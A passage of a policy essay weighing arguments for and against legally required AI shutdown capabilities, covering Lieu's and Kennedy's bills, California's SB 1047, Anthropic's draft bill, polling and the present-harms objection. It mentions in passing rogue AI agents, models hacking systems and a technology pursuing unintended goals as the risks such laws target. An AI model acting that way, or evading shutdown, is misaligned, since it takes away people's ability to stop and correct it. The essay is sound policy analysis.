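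Supporters also distrust voluntary promises, because a company can withdraw them when keeping them would hurt its business. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge covered developing new models rather than shutting down one already in use, but the competitive pressure is the same.

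Voluntary or temporary government arrangements have a similar weakness. In 2024 Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed SB 1047, said most companies were already testing their models to comply with an executive order from President Biden. He said the bill would turn that into law, whereas a future administration could rescind the order. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In July 2026 DW noted that the commitment then in place on pre-release checks was also voluntary and did not mandate a kill switch.

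Companies have given limited support to a shutdown law, although they might be expected to welcome one that binds their rivals if competition is the problem. Lieu's press release lists only advocacy groups, not AI developers, as endorsers of his bill. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has publicly endorsed human-controlled kill switches for stopping agents in an emergency, but that is not an endorsement of a particular bill.

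Anthropic has gone further and drafted its own legislation. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the bill would let the federal government block a model's release or continued operation, but only through a court and only for an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies", so at least one leading developer accepts some form of shutdown authority, though with a much higher threshold than Lieu's.

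### Acting before everyone depends on the technology

The argument about timing goes back to the Collingridge dilemma, which the British academic David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a government can change a new technology fairly easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, other industries have adapted to the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which was hard to remove once manufacturers had designed engines around it.

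Businesses and public services are building frontier AI models into their work. Supporters of an early requirement argue that the more these users depend on a model, the more damage a shutdown does, and the more people will lobby against allowing one. They conclude that a legislature should require a shutdown capability while developers can still design for it and customers can still arrange a backup.

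Collingridge recommended choices that people could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong. He didn't conclude that governments should regulate every new technology early, since early rules rest on guesses. A shutdown capability fits his advice quite well, because lawmakers can require it without predicting which harm will occur. But it doesn't stop people from becoming more dependent on a model. A company could have a well-tested switch that nobody dared to use because too many hospitals relied on the model. Supporters who take Collingridge seriously should care about backups for those users at least as much as the switch.

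Timing also matters politically. Kennedy conceded that his bill was imperfect, but argued that without it his colleagues would never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts". Congress tends to cooperate across party lines after a crisis, as Solender observed in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), and the warnings and hacking incidents of that summer revived interest in Lieu's bill. That interest may not last. When an interviewer asked in April 2026 whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, President Trump said "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). By September he was calling the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

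### What the opinion polls can show

The AI Policy Institute ran the poll that supporters cite most, surveying 1,007 likely voters through opt-in web panels in June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Of those who answered, 86 percent agreed that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," 6 percent disagreed and 9 percent were unsure. Agreement was 88 percent among Democrats, 83 percent among Republicans and 74 percent among voters under 35.

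The question didn't mention a law, a cost or who would control the switch, so Lieu's office overstated the result when it said voters support requiring "this exact kind" of shutdown capability. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that it specified no mechanism, and both Lieu and Kennedy could cite the 86 percent figure as support.

Respondents also weren't shown any argument against the off switch, although the institute included objections in many of its other questions. When it raised government influence over companies and slower AI development as objections to national-security testing of models, 59 percent supported the testing. Testing is a different policy, so that figure can't tell us how far support for an off switch would fall. But the alternatives a question offers can also affect support. In the same survey, 57 percent supported banning local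 data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, compared with 38 percent when the alternative included safeguards.

TIME describes the poll's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, as a nonprofit that advocates caution about AI. Beall, whose AI Policy Network endorsed Lieu's bill, referred to "our polling" in the institute's *New Polling* (2026). The institute says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. That is reassuring about the sample, but repeating a one-sided question doesn't remove its bias.

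The institute's polls from 2024 were mostly about regulation in general. That January, 76 percent of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI, according to a list compiled by Public Citizen (2026). In June 2024, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The Center for AI Safety and the institute also cited polls in which most Californians backed SB 1047, but the center was campaigning for the bill at the time.

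A survey by Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project helps show whether the public still supports AI rules when they would slow development. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. However, Gallup's question was not about shutdowns.

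Campaigners have also tested ways to promote the idea. Engagious (2026) found a message that worked with men and women of both ideologies. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and possible catastrophes, and only then proposed regulations, including a kill switch. Such a test can identify persuasive arguments, but it can't show what voters would think after hearing the other side. The message also used present-day harms to win support for a measure aimed mainly at future ones.

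The polls also don't show how much voters care about a shutdown law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Someone worried about electricity bills could have given that answer. In a discussion published by The Argument, Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the dangers of AI remain theoretical to voters until those dangers affect their own lives. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to change that.

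## The case that the rules look past present-day harms

Some people who want governments to regulate AI still object to shutdown requirements because they think these rules deal with the wrong problem. They point out that AI already harms people through sexual deepfakes, misinformation and discriminatory decisions, whereas a shutdown law prepares for disasters that haven't happened. Critics can make this objection without believing that such a law would be costly or dangerous.

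### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Representative Zoe Lofgren made this objection in a letter to State Senator Scott Wiener on 7 August 2024, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She wrote that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival, and that it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses.

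Lofgren saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties or produce harmful weapons, and she cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the effects of open models. But she saw ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which were "already a problem in our communities". She therefore doubted that the bill would do much about the harms Californians were facing.

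Most of the letter is about her other objections, such as immature testing standards and the effect on open-source software. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, and didn't ask Wiener to add deepfakes or discrimination to it. She did like its plans for a public computing cluster and whistleblower protection.

Other opponents soon made the same argument. Two days later the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the bill emphasised hypothetical risks and neglected "misinformation, discrimination, and workforce displacement". On 15 August Lofgren and seven other Californian members of Congress, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, wrote to Governor Newsom. According to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* (2024), they criticised the bill for focusing on the most extreme risks imaginable instead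 of more immediate ones such as deepfakes.

Wiener strengthened these critics' case when he said, in defence of the bill, that the models it covered did not exist yet. A law that covers no existing model can do little for people AI has already harmed. Some of the bill's scientific supporters were also worried about future models. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote that they feared severe risks from "the next generation of AI".

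In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, dated 11 August, Wiener (2024) rejected the word "existential". He said the bill dealt with tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks, and not with a "Terminator". The bill's definition of critical harm supports him, because it included $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, which is far less severe than human extinction. But Lofgren had also called the risks hypothetical, and Wiener's examples were mostly warnings of what models might soon be able to do.

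He also denied that the bill meant neglecting more immediate concerns. He explained that Congress often combines proposals on one topic into a large package, while California's legislature usually considers them one by one. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on topics including sexual deepfakes, AI-generated child pornography, digital copies of dead performers, deceptive election material and discrimination by automated decision tools. Lawmakers had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending.

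This is a good defence of SB 1047 as a bill, because one bill doesn't need to address every harm. A bill on child pornography, for example, doesn't need to prevent cyberattacks. The same argument is a weaker defence of the legislature's priorities, because a list of pending bills doesn't show how many will pass.

### The scholars' wider argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They had warned about large language models two years earlier in a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots".

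They agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, including watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. But they objected that its letter dealt with imaginary "powerful digital minds" and none of the harms already happening, including the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power.

They also thought that this way of talking shifts the blame. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. If people discuss AI as a mind that might escape, the company that built it looks like a bystander. Lieu's federal bill is open to this criticism because one of its triggers is that the *technology* pursues an unintended goal. Gebru and her colleagues would presumably describe the same event as a company releasing a faulty product. But the company must still be able to stop the product,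 so someone could accept their account of responsibility and support a shutdown requirement too.

They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering a model's output, and artists whose work companies had taken. This adds a concern about fairness to Lofgren's point about evidence. Influential people worry about a catastrophe because it would threaten powerful people too, but gig workers and immigrants have fewer influential advocates.

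*Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that also urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. But the Lords didn't rule out a catastrophe, and their list of immediate concerns included cyberattacks, which Wiener had used as an example of the dangers SB 1047 addressed.

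### The argument in 2026

The warnings and hacking incidents of 2026 gave the critics new examples to cite. Two days after President Trump and AI executives signed voluntary safety standards, Democracy Now! interviewed Gebru in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She accused technology leaders of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing the systems' faults. She said the executives were lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws, and called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written for its own benefit.

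That charge fits the voluntary standards better than Lieu's bill, which has heavy fines and no AI developer among its listed endorsers. It is also stronger against the bill Anthropic drafted, which sets a much higher threshold for stopping a model.

Gebru has also criticised the speed of the new proposals. According to *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, an article in Argentina's MDZ, she thinks that politicians act on company press releases without consulting independent experts, and that this haste produces badly drafted laws. Her example is the shrinking gap between technical announcements and bills from Bernie Sanders. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence altogether, so the example applies only indirectly to the shutdown bills. Lieu's draft, at least, predates the public disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in.

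Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, makes a narrower complaint. She takes misinformation seriously but told NDTV that extinction was not a credible risk (*Extinction Not A Credible Risk*). She recalled that OpenAI's Sam Altman had thought GPT-2, a much earlier model, too dangerous to release. Many models more powerful than GPT-2 have come out since.

The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* also argues that the more people talk about what the technology might decide to do, the less they talk about what its makers are choosing to do now. But it says it is good that the alarm has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. If that is right, fear of a catastrophe may help other AI laws pass.

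Critics of shutdown laws don't all share these concerns. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) criticized Lieu's bill over government power and harm to innovation. Neither objection depends on whether deepfakes have harmed anyone.

### What Newsom objected to

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), dated 29 September, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by the cost and quantity of computing used to train them, regardless of their actual risks. This reason differs from the present-harms argument, although the veto can seem to support that argument because he had just signed a series of bills on existing problems.

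He thought this test would leave out smaller, specialised models that might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than large ones, and so give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He complained that the bill's standards did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

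Lofgren objected to the harms the bill targeted and Newsom to the systems it covered, so a law could satisfy one of them and not the other. For example, requiring every power station to be able to switch off any AI it used, whatever the model's size, would meet Newsom's objection but still guard against a disaster that hasn't happened. If a law made only the largest developers label synthetic images, it would address a present harm but select companies in the way Newsom disliked.

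Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His warning about small models was a prediction about what "may emerge". But like Lofgren, he called for rules based on evidence. She praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), where she also said regulation should be federal.

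The veto message doesn't mention the shutdown requirement, so it is little evidence of what Newsom thought of that clause. Two years later, his administration recommended shutdown rules for developers of large systems, based on catastrophic risk. Those recommendations are open to Lofgren's objection and, to some extent, to Newsom's own.

### Evidence, priority and attention

The present-harms criticism combines three claims:

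- there is little evidence that the feared events will happen;
- harms with known victims deserve priority;
- attention to catastrophic risks takes attention away from present-day harms.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. The claim about evidence also depends on when it is made, and Lofgren made it two years before the Hugging Face break-in. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, disputed the reasoning from an "intelligence explosion" to human extinction, but that argument is less relevant to the cyberattacks that worried Wiener, since a person can think extinction far-fetched and still think a billion-dollar cyberattack quite likely.

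People can argue for giving priority to known harms without dismissing future ones. A government that acts against sexual deepfakes can interview victims, find out how the images spread, and check after a year whether the law has helped. It can't easily check a shutdown requirement this way, because if no catastrophe follows, the law may have worked or there may never have been any danger. Lawmakers with limited time have a good reason to prefer a policy whose results they can check.

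The problem with this reasoning is that nobody can identify the people a successful preventive law has saved from harm, such as those who would have drowned without flood defences. If lawmakers always insisted on known victims, they could act only after somebody had been hurt.

"Priority" can also mean several things, such as dealing with present harms first or spending more money on them. Neither is a reason to vote against a shutdown requirement that costs little to meet and is already up for a vote. To justify voting against it, a critic must also argue that passing the bill would prevent something better, or that the bill is bad for other reasons. The claim about attention is therefore the most important of the three for deciding how to vote.

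Experts don't offer lawmakers a clear order of priority either. In the 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 international experts chose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent chose them. Centralisation of power followed with 23.5 percent, and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Dangerous capabilities, a more future-oriented concern, received 21.6 percent. Cyberattacks are also hard to class as either a present harm or a future risk, since criminals already carry them out and a large enough one would be a catastrophe.

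### Do warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms?

Warnings about catastrophe divert attention from present harms only if they reduce concern or action on those harms below what it would otherwise have been. Unequal news coverage of the two subjects doesn't show this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the steps of the distraction argument and questions the causes it assumes. For instance, ChatGPT may have increased both investment in AI and worry about existential risk, which is a simpler explanation than talk of the risk driving the investment. The paper accepts that warnings could distract people if they are very abstract, concern only future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

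Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

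One group of participants read five headlines and short opening texts about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The first study measured only capability, the second measured likelihood and impact separately, and the third measured all three.

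The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of *immediate* harms. A negative number would support the claim that warnings distract people from those harms. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

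| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

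Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. It falls just short of statistical significance, and it didn't recur in the larger third study. The only clear effect was the opposite, as people in the first study became slightly more worried about immediate harms. In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that a person who reads about an AI catastrophe stops caring about deepfakes, but even for that purpose it has limits. Participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. They could also rate every kind of risk highly, because a rating scale doesn't force them to choose. The control group read nothing about AI, so reading about AI at all might have raised concern about every kind of harm and hidden a small distracting effect.

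### Why a survey can't settle what a legislature will do

A blog post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, concluded from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes's announcement of the paper was equally sweeping, as is the paper's title. But the experiments measured only what individuals thought. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of attention to present problems.

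The legislative agenda could narrow even if the public remained as concerned as before about every harm. Voters can worry about one harm without worrying less about another, but a committee has a fixed number of hearing days, and its staff can draft and negotiate only so many bills. A governor who has promised to pass one difficult law may also have to make concessions that rule out another.

*Anthropomorphism in the Age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted from present harms, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

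One way this could happen is through the choice of experts. Emily Bender complains that news coverage is credulous towards people in the industry and ignores their critics or treats them as mere sceptics, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. If lawmakers choose witnesses in the same way, they may hear a lot about rogue agents and little about automated hiring. That could affect a bill even if no voter had changed their mind.

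### What lawmakers actually passed

California's 2024 session offers rough evidence that SB 1047 did not take up so much attention that other AI bills failed. The bill was before the legislature for most of the year, and large technology companies and members of Congress opposed it. Yet when Newsom vetoed it, he said he had signed "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks" of AI in the previous 30 days. Three bills he signed that year restricted deceptive political content made with AI, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026).

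Nobody can know whether lawmakers would have passed more bills on present harms without SB 1047, a major bill on catastrophic risk. Still, they evidently had time for both SB 1047 and many bills on present harms, and the governor vetoed SB 1047.

California made much less progress on some present harms than on others. In May 2025, protection against discrimination was still the subject of draft bills there, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). That supports the critics, because discrimination was one of Lofgren's main examples. But company lobbying would explain the delay at least as well as a lack of attention would. Wiener had told Lofgren that several of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the other bills on his list, though he isn't a neutral witness because he wanted his own bill to pass.

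In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America warned that it could stop California from enforcing its laws on election deepfakes and could defeat the state's draft bills on discrimination. A general moratorium would also have threatened frontier-safety laws, so people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophes both had reason to oppose it.

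The states have passed far more laws on deepfakes than on frontier safety. By 2026, most states had at least one law against sexual or election deepfakes, while California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier safety. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers nonconsensual sexual images, including deepfakes, in 2025, but had passed no comparable law on frontier models by the start of December 2026. Counting laws can't show how much effort went into each, because a small change to the criminal law counts the same as a new system of regulation. But the counts make it hard to argue that fear of catastrophe has kept American legislatures from addressing deepfakes.

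### When time runs short

Wiener's answer to Lofgren was, in effect, that a legislature can address both present harms and future risks. Some members of Congress are trying to do so. Senator Josh Hawley has proposed a federal review of frontier models before release, as well as the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, co-sponsors both bills. According to Reason in April 2026, the GUARD Act was the most likely of the current AI bills to become law.

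The critics can reply that time, money and political capital are limited, and that competition for them increased after the Hugging Face break-in. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed Lieu's bill alongside proposals to audit frontier developers, ban superintelligence and control AI agents. The House then had one week left before its election break. The article was about responses to doomsday warnings, though, so its list would naturally emphasise such bills.

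Later events don't fit the theory very well. Kennedy's shutdown bill failed in the Senate. By late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). So with little time left, the measure most likely to pass dealt with a present cost to consumers.

The critics have a better example in California. A governor can press lawmakers for only a few things in his last weeks in office, and Newsom chose his recommendations on catastrophic risk as one of them. Those recommendations leave out discrimination, job losses and the safety of children. Whether his choice hurts the victims of present-day harms depends on what the new legislature takes up in January.

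## The case that the rules are premature or harmful

Many opponents of shutdown rules object for reasons that don't depend on present harms such as deepfakes. They fear that the rules would discourage companies from publishing models, hold American developers back or cover ordinary software. Some also argue that a legal minimum makes companies less careful, or that Congress doesn't yet know enough to write one. Several of these objections apply to any shutdown requirement, but lawmakers could meet others by changing a few words in a particular draft.

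### Open models and the fear of deletion

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote probably the most influential attack on SB 1047's shutdown clause. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...* (2024), she argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if they thought somebody might delete it. She expected universities to suffer badly because their students and researchers study models that companies have published. Ion Stoica, who directs a computing laboratory at Berkeley, echoed her concerns, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also sided with Li and called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024).

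Li's explanation doesn't fit open models, because a developer can't delete weights that somebody has already downloaded. A better argument for the same conclusion is that if the law required developers to be able to stop every copy of a model, they would stop publishing weights, because they couldn't comply if they did. Programmers and students would lose access to new models, though they could keep the ones they had already downloaded.

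Whether SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control depended on wording that changed during 2024. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before Newsom vetoed the bill, describes the changes. Early versions clearly limited the duty to models under the developer's control. An amendment of 20 June applied that limit to derivatives, including unmodified copies, but also required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model", without mentioning control. A published model is still a covered model, so a cautious lawyer might have warned a company that the duty extended to copies on other people's machines. The final amendments applied the control limit to covered models as well.

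Li published her article on 6 August, when the June wording was current. Some people said she had misrepresented the bill. Brookings accuses opponents of misdescribing several of the bill's provisions but calls Li's case "more ambiguous", which seems fair. The June text, unlike the final one, gave some support to the fear that open models were at risk, although her claim about deleted downloads was wrong.

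Developers of open models still had a reason to worry, but it came from a different part of the bill, so deleting the shutdown clause would not have removed it. SB 1047 required reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and a jury might have decided that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless. Brookings notes that determined people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a company could hardly claim that its safeguards would survive publication. But developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill may have added little to their risk.

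Some supporters wanted the rules partly to make companies think harder before publishing their models. According to Kohler, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted that open models have benefits but warned of irreversible harm, which a company can't prevent by forbidding illegal activity in its terms of service.

The federal bill that Congressman Ted Lieu published repeats a problem that California fixed. It requires a company to be able to stop inference of its covered technology, and doesn't limit this to copies the company controls. If a company earned $500 million a year by selling access to a model and also published the weights, the bill, read literally, would require it to be able to stop the model on machines it doesn't control. A company that published weights but ran no service might be exempt, because the bill covers only technology offered through a programming interface,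 a hosted service or something similar.

Lieu probably doesn't intend the literal reading. In August, when he urged Congress to pass the bill, he pointed to hacking by "advanced closed-weight models", according to his office. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also settle the matter by rule, since the bill requires the Secretary to consider how developers make their weights available. But a developer deciding whether to publish a model next year would have to guess what that rule will be. Adding California's phrase "controlled by a developer" to the bill would remove the doubt.

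Li conceded that academic models fell below SB 1047's threshold, but worried that better-funded ones would exceed it in future. Lieu's bill exempts models that an institution offers only for academic use. That protects a university that trains its own model, but most students would still depend on companies choosing to publish their models.

### What the companies said, and what it would cost

Google, Meta and OpenAI argued in 2024 that SB 1047 should have regulated harmful uses of models rather than their development, and that regulating development would hurt American competitiveness. OpenAI added that the federal government should handle national-security risks. According to Kohler, Wiener partly agreed, in that he would have welcomed a strong federal law to replace his own.

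Neither argument the companies made against SB 1047 works as well against Lieu's bill. That bill is federal, and it mostly concerns models already in service, since its list of what a company must be able to stop leaves out training. The companies may have other reasons to oppose the bill.

Investors in small companies made more alarming claims. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, promoted the idea that programmers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. The early text required developers to submit safety plans under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California means knowingly making a false statement. Wiener answered that honest mistakes and wrong predictions didn't count. The legislature still replaced the penalty with civil liability, so the objection no longer applied by the time the bill reached Newsom.

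The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that new developers would have to make a "substantial upfront investment". Brookings answers that the bill applied only to developers spending very large sums on computing. A single training run at the $100 million threshold would have used more than two-fifths of the $230 million that Li's own startup, World Labs, had raised, according to Fortune (2024).

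Opponents give few figures for what the rules would cost. Li's article contains no estimate of the cost of a shutdown capability, and neither do the arguments from companies and their investors that Kohler and Brookings report. *Reason*'s 2026 criticism of Lieu's bill uses an analogy instead of a figure. The bill would require the Secretary to consider the cost to small businesses but doesn't estimate it either, and Lieu gives no figures to support his claim that the law wouldn't slow developers down.

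The smallest company that Lieu's bill covers earns $500 million a year from its technology. A shutdown capability would have to cost $50 million a year to take a tenth of that revenue. That seems a lot for controls over servers the company already runs, although frequent drills and backup systems could be expensive. An estimate of what SB 1047 as a whole would have cost would overstate the cost of its shutdown clause, because the bill also required annual audits and detailed safety plans.

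The critics have a slightly stronger point about how the cost is distributed. Writing software controls and training a response team cost roughly the same however many customers a company has. If they cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue on them, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent. Any mandate with a large fixed cost gives the biggest companies an advantage over those just above the threshold. A legislature can reduce this advantage by raising the threshold or letting smaller developers meet a simpler standard, but can't remove it entirely.

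But Bengio wrote in an opinion article for Fortune (2024) that SB 1047 would advance innovation in the long term, partly by giving companies a reason to invest in safety research. That is plausible for a bill that required safety testing, but a duty to keep a working off switch would probably lead to much less research.

### Competition with China

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told *Reason* that Lieu's bill could put American developers at a disadvantage because "American law does not govern Chinese systems". *Reason* compared AI with commercial drones, for which the United States demanded years of approvals and paperwork while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. Thierer added that drones deliver blood to remote villages in Africa, but American law prevents such deliveries in the United States.

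Whether the comparison with drones holds depends on how a law restricts the technology. A company that needs approval before it can fly a drone loses time even if the drone is safe. Lieu's bill requires no approval before release, so a company could launch a model as soon as it finished testing, provided it could stop the model afterwards. The comparison fits SB 1047 better, because that bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Fortune, 2024). A cautious company might have delayed a release while its lawyers worked out what "unreasonable" meant. Even for drones, regulation is only part of the explanation, since China also had cheap manufacturing.

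Thierer is right about jurisdiction, but the disadvantage to American companies is smaller than it sounds. Kennedy described his bill as applying to anyone who sells an advanced model in the United States, and Lieu's definition of a covered company doesn't mention nationality either. A Chinese company that sold enough would legally have the same duty as an American one, although the US government might struggle to enforce it. In other countries, only the American company would bear the cost, but nobody has shown that this cost is large enough to affect which company wins the competition.

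Customers' fear of losing the service would be a more serious problem for American companies. A foreign bank might worry that an American official could order its supplier to switch a model off, and choose an open-weight model that it can run itself. The bank would have good reason to worry, because the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone in June 2026. This objection applies to laws that let officials order a shutdown, as Lieu's bill would. A law that left the decision with the company, as Kennedy proposed, would give foreign customers little new to fear. Critics of Lieu's bill would still have to explain how much it adds to the risk that export law already creates.

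### Would a doctor need a kill switch?

Rand Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in prescription software. According to Anews, he warned more broadly when he blocked Kennedy's bill that an open-ended mandate could affect AI throughout the economy, including search engines. A medical software company can't tell from Kennedy's phrase "an advanced AI model" whether the bill would cover it.

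The thresholds in Lieu's bill would exclude almost all doctors who use prescription software and companies that make it. A doctor who uses the software but doesn't offer it to anyone else isn't covered. A company that trained its own small model to make the software would fall below the cost threshold. If it built the software on another company's frontier model, it could be covered, but only if it earned at least $500 million a year from that technology. A very large health-software company might qualify, and could then meet much of the duty by being able to stop sending requests to the model.

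Paul's worry about search engines was more realistic, because a company that uses a frontier model to write answers at the top of its search results could easily be large enough to qualify. Whether it does could still be disputed, since the bill counts revenue "from such technology" without explaining how to divide advertising income between the AI answers and the ordinary links below them. But even if the company qualified, having to be able to turn off the AI answers would hardly endanger the search engine.

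Opponents of SB 1047 had made similar claims about its breadth. Li said it would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs", who couldn't predict every use of their models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that it applied to anyone who fine-tuned a model, whatever the cost. Brookings says both misunderstood whom the bill covered, but acknowledges that the bill had some real faults. Under the 16 May version, for example, someone could alter another company's model indefinitely and the original developer would remain liable. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which Kohler describes as a response to open-source programmers' concerns, made a company that altered a model extensively responsible for the result.

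Kennedy could therefore answer Paul by putting a cost threshold in his bill. But any threshold that exempts the doctor's software also exempts other small models, including dangerous ones, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly for that reason. For a shutdown duty, missing a few small models is probably better than covering harmless ones, since a small specialised model rarely runs services for millions of people.

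### Can a legal minimum make companies less safe?

Thierer also predicted that a mandate would become the "lowest common denominator", a standard that every company would try to meet but not exceed, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer than their rivals. He called the result a false baseline of safety.

This could happen, but whether a law does more harm than good depends on how careful companies were before it. If two developers are equally likely to have a rogue agent, and one can stop it in 10 minutes while the other needs eight hours, the average is about four hours. If a law then requires both to do it within one hour, and the faster company lets its standards slip to that level, the average still falls to one hour. But if the slower company had needed only 70 minutes, the average would have risen from 40 minutes to an hour, and Thierer would be right.

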